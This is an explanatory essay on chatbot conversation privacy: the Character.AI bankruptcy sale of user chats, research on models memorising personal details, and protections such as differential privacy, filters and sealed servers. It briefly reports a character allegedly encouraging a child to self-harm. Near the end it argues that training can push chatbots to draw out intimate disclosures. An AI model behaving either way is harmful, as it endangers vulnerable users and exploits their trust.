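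They start with Character.AI's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They also argue that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that contain sensitive details or that people wrote as minors. Federal law is narrower and prohibits a company from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

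The company says it is selling a business and that the chats go with it. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said it was transferring users' information so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

The ordinary meaning of the words can support both positions. Someone who reads "we do not sell personal information" would probably not expect that information to be auctioned. But a company can refrain from selling data to brokers and still expect its customer records to go to whoever buys the business. A user who regards a character as a friend would probably be much more upset to lose the whole chat history than to learn that the app had a new owner.

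To keep the histories available, though, the buyer only has to store the chats and let the characters read them. The judge could approve the transfer and still limit the buyer's freedom to train new models on the chats, use them to choose ads or sell them again. Those limits would meet much of the states' objection without taking anything from users. The buyer might pay less or withdraw, which would show how much it valued those other uses.

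The states also worried that, once the deal closed, the buyer could pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling users or the court. Without a condition binding anyone who later receives the data, even a careful buyer could protect users only while it kept the business. The states also complained that Character.AI had told bidders things about its safety failures that it hadn't told the court.

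California's companion chatbot law wouldn't stop the buyer from training on the chats or using them for ads. If the court order doesn't settle these matters, users will depend largely on general privacy and consumer protection law, which would still apply after the sale, and on the buyer's own policy.

### Whether deleting the chats would be enough

In a letter to the judge dated 12 November, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, warned that data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the chats. He also wrote that users' conversations are built into the company's language models, so removing the chats from the sale would not remove them from the models. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he mentioned model deletion, also called "algorithmic disgorgement", as a remedy with precedent. The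 letter didn't ask the court for any particular order.

The states went further and asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing the FTC's earlier model deletion orders. Jones points out that Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Kentucky alleges in a lawsuit that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

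The argument for excluding the models rests on two concerns. The first is that somebody might recover personal information from a model after the company has deleted the original chats, though a particular person's conversation would be hard to recover. The second applies even if nothing can be recovered. If the company had no right to train on a child's chats, deleting them would still let it sell the product they improved and keep the money.

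In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The parties settled in October 2026, but Jones notes that the settlement left open whether Setzer's chats remained in the company's dataset and whether the company had used them for training.

If selling the models were banned completely, the app might stop working, because the characters can't answer without a model. Both users and the company's creditors would then lose out. A less drastic remedy might be possible if the company's training records show which data went into each model. The court or the ombudsman could then identify the models trained on children's chats and require the buyer to replace them within a fixed time. The records would also show whether this plan was practical, which is a good reason to examine them before the sale closes.

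### The auction result

The company announced the auction's result on 2 December. The table combines its announcement with The News International's report, which gives the cash figure and describes the exclusions from Disney's licence.

| | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | $20 million |
| Main assets | The Character.AI brand, website, mobile apps, AI models and certain other assets | A non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain intellectual property, plus certain legal claims belonging to the company |
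| Adult users' accounts and chats | Included | Excluded |
| Under-18 users' accounts and data | Excluded | Excluded |

Disney's licence never expires, but it is non-exclusive, so others can use the same technology. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the states had objected to this deal separately. Leaving out the chat histories keeps Disney from reading them, but it doesn't resolve the Consumer Federation of America's concern if the licensed technology includes models trained on them.

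The exclusion of under-18 accounts from the Smirks and Pangs deal nominally met one of the states' main demands. It probably won't cover every child, because it can work only for accounts the company recognises as minors'. A 13-year-old who gave a false date of birth could have years of chats in an account marked as adult. The deal includes the models, and the announcement doesn't say whether the company will delete the excluded data or whether the exclusion covers copies in training datasets.

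According to the company, the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. The states would hardly call those standards high, and a statement in a press release is much weaker than a duty in a contract or court order. The contract of 16 November contained no such duty, and the announcement doesn't mention a new one.

Neither sale is final until Judge Shannon approves it. The court moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. If the Smirks and Pangs deal fails, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

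### What the price says about the chats

Dividing the cash by the approximate number of US accounts gives

$24.7 million / 21 million accounts ≈ $1.18 per account.

The money also pays for the brand, the apps, the models and the chance to keep earning from existing users, so this figure isn't the price of one person's chats. The calculation leaves out accounts outside the United States but includes the 2.1 million under-18 accounts, whose data isn't part of the deal. Many accounts may also be dormant. Smalley cites a court filing that gives Character.AI 12 million monthly users worldwide, far fewer than its US accounts alone.

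The bidding is another reason to doubt that the figure reflects the value of the data. The opening offer of $10 million came to about 48 cents per account. Less than three weeks later, the cash offer was almost two and a half times as high, although the chats were much the same and the company had removed the under-18 accounts. Competition between bidders is a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in the value of the chats.

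To find out what the chats are worth, we would need bids for the same business with and without them. Disney's purchase is the closest available comparison. Disney paid $20 million without getting the app or the chats, which suggests that Character.AI's technology had considerable value on its own. But Disney also received legal claims and may have plans for the technology that nobody else has, so we can't calculate the chats' value by subtracting one price from the other.

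Some of the chats may have reduced the price. A conversation in which a character encouraged a child to self-harm is possible training data, but it is also evidence in a lawsuit. Smirks and Pangs insisted on protection from claims over past interactions, and the lawsuits had already put off other buyers. Those lawsuits were mainly about harm to children, so a company facing fewer of them might get a much better price for similar chats.

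The bankruptcy is also evidence that intimate chats don't by themselves make a companion app profitable. Character.AI had millions of users and trained on their conversations, yet it was losing at least $8 million a month. The data may have improved its product, but not enough to cover its costs.

The forced sale shows that a provider may treat chats as part of the business and try to pass them to an owner the users never chose. Even people who trust a provider completely therefore have reason to care how long it keeps their conversations, since a later owner can't receive chats that the provider has already erased. We can't tell from one forced sale what a healthy provider's logs are worth, because a profitable company can use its chats for years without putting a price on them.

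## Ways to keep chats out of the company's reach

Even if a provider deletes a chat before anyone sells it, the provider can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. The most reliable protections therefore act before training, by changing the text or preventing the provider from reading it.

### Why a model can't easily forget

A provider can find and delete a stored message, but it cannot isolate what a model learned from it. Each training example slightly changes a huge set of parameters, and later examples change the same parameters again, so nobody can identify the ones that contain one woman's account of her marriage. The only sure way to remove the account's influence is to retrain the model without it, which no provider would do for a single request.

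Machine unlearning, an alternative that needs less computing, trains a finished model a little further to make it less likely to produce certain text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* and found that it needed careful tuning and a good sample of the text to suppress. To target one person's chat, a provider would presumably need the chat itself, which it may already have deleted at that person's request.

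### How often private details come back

A model can memorise particular text as well as general patterns, and repetition makes this more likely. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models, giving them extra training on new data. They hid 800 email addresses and phone numbers in that data, repeating each between one and 50 times, and tested whether someone who already knew the surrounding text could recover them.

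The researchers almost never recovered details that appeared only once. Among those that appeared ten times, they recovered 88% from Gemma 2 and 64% from Llama 3.2. They recovered almost nothing from the newer Gemma 3 at ten repetitions, but 62% at 50. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening could easily mention a husband's name 50 times, though few people type their phone number that often.

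Szep and colleagues trained models on 26,306 real discharge reports from a German hospital and found a much weaker link between how often a name appeared in the reports and how often the models produced it. The first explained less than a quarter of the variation in the second. The results probably differ because Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce personal details, whereas the hospital models had to write follow-up plans, which didn't need patients' names. Training a chatbot only to write replies would be closer to the hospital study, though replies often repeat what the user said.

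Some apparent leaks may also be guesses. In the strictest hospital test, the largest model produced the right name 51 times before it was trained on the reports and 40 times afterward.

Christakis cites two results on commercial models that seem to conflict. Researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, but Google found no personal information in the outputs that its own tests classed as memorised. Repetition could explain the difference, because the web is full of passages from Harry Potter, while most private details appear in very few places. The risk to any one chat therefore looks low but not zero, and it probably rises for people who tell the same story many times.

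### Filtering, rewriting and noise

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Christakis notes that it reduces memorisation without eliminating it. It also works better on copied web pages than on chats, because someone who returns to the same problem for months describes it in new words each time.

Filters look for identifying details. OpenAI has released one called Privacy Filter and uses a version of it in its own work. On a standard test it caught 98% of the personal details, but OpenAI warns that it is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss unusual identifiers. The eight categories of information it looks for include names, addresses and account numbers, but not illnesses or affairs.

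Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, tested this weakness in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). They created medical records for 100 fictional patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name, and mixed them with 5,000 other records. Privacy Filter removed the patients' names and addresses but left the drug names. Models trained on the filtered records generally memorized the drugs about as well as models trained on the originals.

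A better compromise was to have a language model rewrite each record, replacing rare details with plausible fictional ones. This protected the drug names much better and reduced performance less than the strongest alternative. But rewriting every record takes a lot of computing and can introduce errors. In the researchers' example, the rewritten record listed imatinib, a cancer drug, for a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay.

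The strongest alternative was differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. The training program caps the change that each example can cause and then adds random noise. For any result that the model might produce, this guarantees that

P(result, trained with her chat) ≤ e^ε × P(result, trained without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. Suppose a model that never saw the woman's ten-digit phone number has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. Since e⁵ is about 148, the chance after training on her chat is at most

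148 × 0.0000000001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.001%

The guarantee covers one example at a time, so it weakens quickly if the number appears in many examples, and at 50 repetitions it is no longer useful. In practice, though, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the hidden details in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 repetitions.

The models also became less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma 2's from 87% to 74%. Noor and colleagues used the same training settings with and without noise, which may exaggerate the loss, since Szep and colleagues report that differential privacy often needs larger batches and longer training. Szep and colleagues also found that results with differential privacy varied a lot between runs. All of Noor and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards, so the leak rates and accuracy losses don't carry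 over directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Protections that rest on a promise

Gemini, Claude and Grok have private modes much like ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of training. They are easy to use and worth using, but the provider's servers still receive readable text. Christakis points out that companies rarely promise that staff won't sample or open these chats. As with a training opt-out, the user relies on the company to follow its own rules.

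Microsoft's documents show how hard it can be to know what those rules are. On a help page, the company says it trains on Copilot conversations unless the user opts out. But Microsoft (2026) told readers in March that Copilot doesn't use their prompts, files or chat history to train its "foundational models" unless they opt in. One page may be out of date, or the company may train other kinds of model by default, and a user has no way to find out which is true.

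Microsoft says it removes identifying and sensitive details from chats before training on them. This goes further than a promise alone because it changes the training data. But outsiders can't check how well it works, and King and colleagues warn that US state laws may not clearly require companies to do it. The original chat also stays on Microsoft's servers, and the company offers no opt-out from human review.

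### Models on the user's own device

A model that runs on a person's own phone or computer can keep the conversation on the device, which leaves the provider with nothing to train on, review or sell. Anyone with the right hardware and some technical skill can run a freely available model this way, though Christakis notes that local models are usually weaker and often lack memory, web access and voice.

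Apple Intelligence handles simpler requests on the device and sends harder ones to Apple's remote servers, a system called Private Cloud Compute. Axios notes that Apple's privacy protections don't cover requests the user chooses to pass to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

### Servers that the operator can't read

Private Cloud Compute is one of the systems that process chats in sealed hardware. The chip isolates part of the server's memory so that the company running the server can't read it. Before the user's device sends anything, the chip produces a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The device then checks the fingerprint against a list of approved software, a step called attestation. If the fingerprint is on the list, the device encrypts the message so that only the sealed part of the server can decrypt it.

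In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires its system to use personal data only to answer the request. The system may not keep the data afterwards, even in a log, and Apple's staff may not see it during processing. The independent security firm Trail of Bits agreed in its assessment, *PCC* (2024), that this could work for answering questions but not for training, because a model trained on the data would retain something of it. A provider therefore can't train on a chat and also promise to leave no trace of it.

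Apple publishes its Private Cloud Compute software for inspection and gives outside researchers access to live servers in a research mode. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that the system would also run on Google's servers, with a tamper-evident record of every machine. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it acknowledges that sealed chips alone don't stop every attack.

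Meta uses similar technology for Incognito Chat, its private mode for Meta AI on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) states that not even Meta can read these conversations, that it doesn't save them, and that messages disappear by default. It also criticises other apps' incognito modes because their operators can still see the questions and answers, which is true of temporary chats. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, Meta has published a technical paper on the design so that outsiders can review it. Experts can check the paper for mistakes in the design, but they also need to inspect the running software to know that Meta followed it.

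Confer is an independent chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to heise online's *Confer*, the user's device creates and keeps the encryption keys, so Confer can't use them. Sealed hardware runs freely available models and sends back an encrypted answer. The project is open source, and people with the skills can check the code running on the server, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. Everyone else has to trust those people, and all users have to trust the chipmaker. Matching the code's fingerprint shows only which program is running, and that program may still contain a flaw.

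### Sealed Mode

Christakis wants large providers to build something similar into their ordinary chatbots. The proposal, called Sealed Mode, is a clearly labelled section of the app for chats about health and wellbeing. The provider would not use these chats for training or advertising and would delete them quickly. Staff could open one only in exceptional cases, and each access would be recorded. Encryption and, where feasible, sealed hardware would back up these rules.

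Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep information for later use. With the user's permission, it would store a health profile with details such as conditions, medicines and allergies, and use it only within Sealed Mode. Microsoft's Copilot Health feature already offers a separate profile that users can view and delete, but its help page describes no technical barrier to the company reading it.

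Christakis leaves open who would check that a provider kept its word. A company could declare that it complied, which is quick but hard to verify. An industry standard or an official certificate would be more credible but might not keep up with changes to the product.

The most serious objection is that a provider can't help someone in danger if it can't see the chat. Software inside the sealed system could still notice a suicidal message and show a helpline number. But involving a person would require letting them see the chat, so each false alarm would expose a private conversation. Suppose that one chat in 1,000 involves real danger, and that the software catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million chats, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 92% of the opened chats would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, but real danger is rare enough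 that the problem would remain with much better software. Christakis would allow such escalation only for severe warning signs and would require audits. That seems better than routine review or no escalation at all, though it would miss some people.

Privacy can also hide the company's own failures. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise a chatbot when its maker can't see what users asked. Researchers could still test it with their own accounts, but they couldn't study real users' conversations unless those users had kept copies, which is unlikely in a mode that deletes everything by default. This would make it harder to find out whether a chatbot pushes users to reveal private information.

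People could also use a sealed mode to hide illegal requests, so Christakis would have the chatbot refuse or redirect anything outside health and wellbeing. This restriction might work badly for the woman with the failing marriage. Her drinking belongs in a health chat, but her rent and her husband's affair might not. If the chatbot sent her elsewhere to discuss those, she would have to tell the most revealing part of her story without protection.

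Sealed processing costs money too, and it can make a service slower or remove features. Christakis accepts this but argues that providers should state the trade-offs openly and keep them small. Personalisation suffers most in designs that store nothing, because users have to explain everything again each time. A profile encrypted with the user's own key would avoid much of that repetition, but a user who lost the key would also lose the profile.

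### Which measures change the incentive

| Measure | Training | Personalisation | Advertising | Incentive to draw out more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Stops for new chats, with exceptions | Continues | Continues | Mostly remains |
| Temporary chat | Stops, by promise | Stops | No ads in ChatGPT's version | Weaker for that chat |
| Removing identifiers or adding noise | Continues, with less risk | Continues | Continues | Remains |
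| Model on the user's device | Stops | Possible on the device | Stops, unless the app picks ads there | Mostly gone |
| Sealed server | Stops | Limited | Stops, unless the sealed software picks ads | Mostly gone |
| Sealed Mode | Stops, with narrow safety exceptions | Separate health profile only | Stops | Mostly gone for those chats |

Filtering and differential privacy only limit the harm, because they make it harder to recover one person's words but are designed to preserve patterns shared by many people. If thousands of users react warmly to personal questions, training can still lead a chatbot to ask more of them, even if nobody can extract any one user's reply. Safer training data could even strengthen the company's motive to draw out intimate conversations, because collecting more of them would carry less risk.

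Local and sealed systems can remove a company's main rewards for collecting intimate chats, since it can't use chats it can't read for training or ad profiles. The hardware alone doesn't guarantee this, because a company could write sealed software that chose an ad based on the chat and sent out only the ad's name. Apple's rule against any use beyond answering the request would forbid that, and outsiders could check the published code for it. The protection also covers only the chats people choose to have on these systems. Meta can't profit from the contents of an Incognito Chat, but it still uses ordinary Meta AI chats to choose ads in most countries.

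Even if a subscription company had no access to chats, it might still hope that confiding keeps users attached. A model that had already learned to ask personal questions would also keep asking them on a private server or a user's own laptop, where the answers would no longer be useful to the developer.
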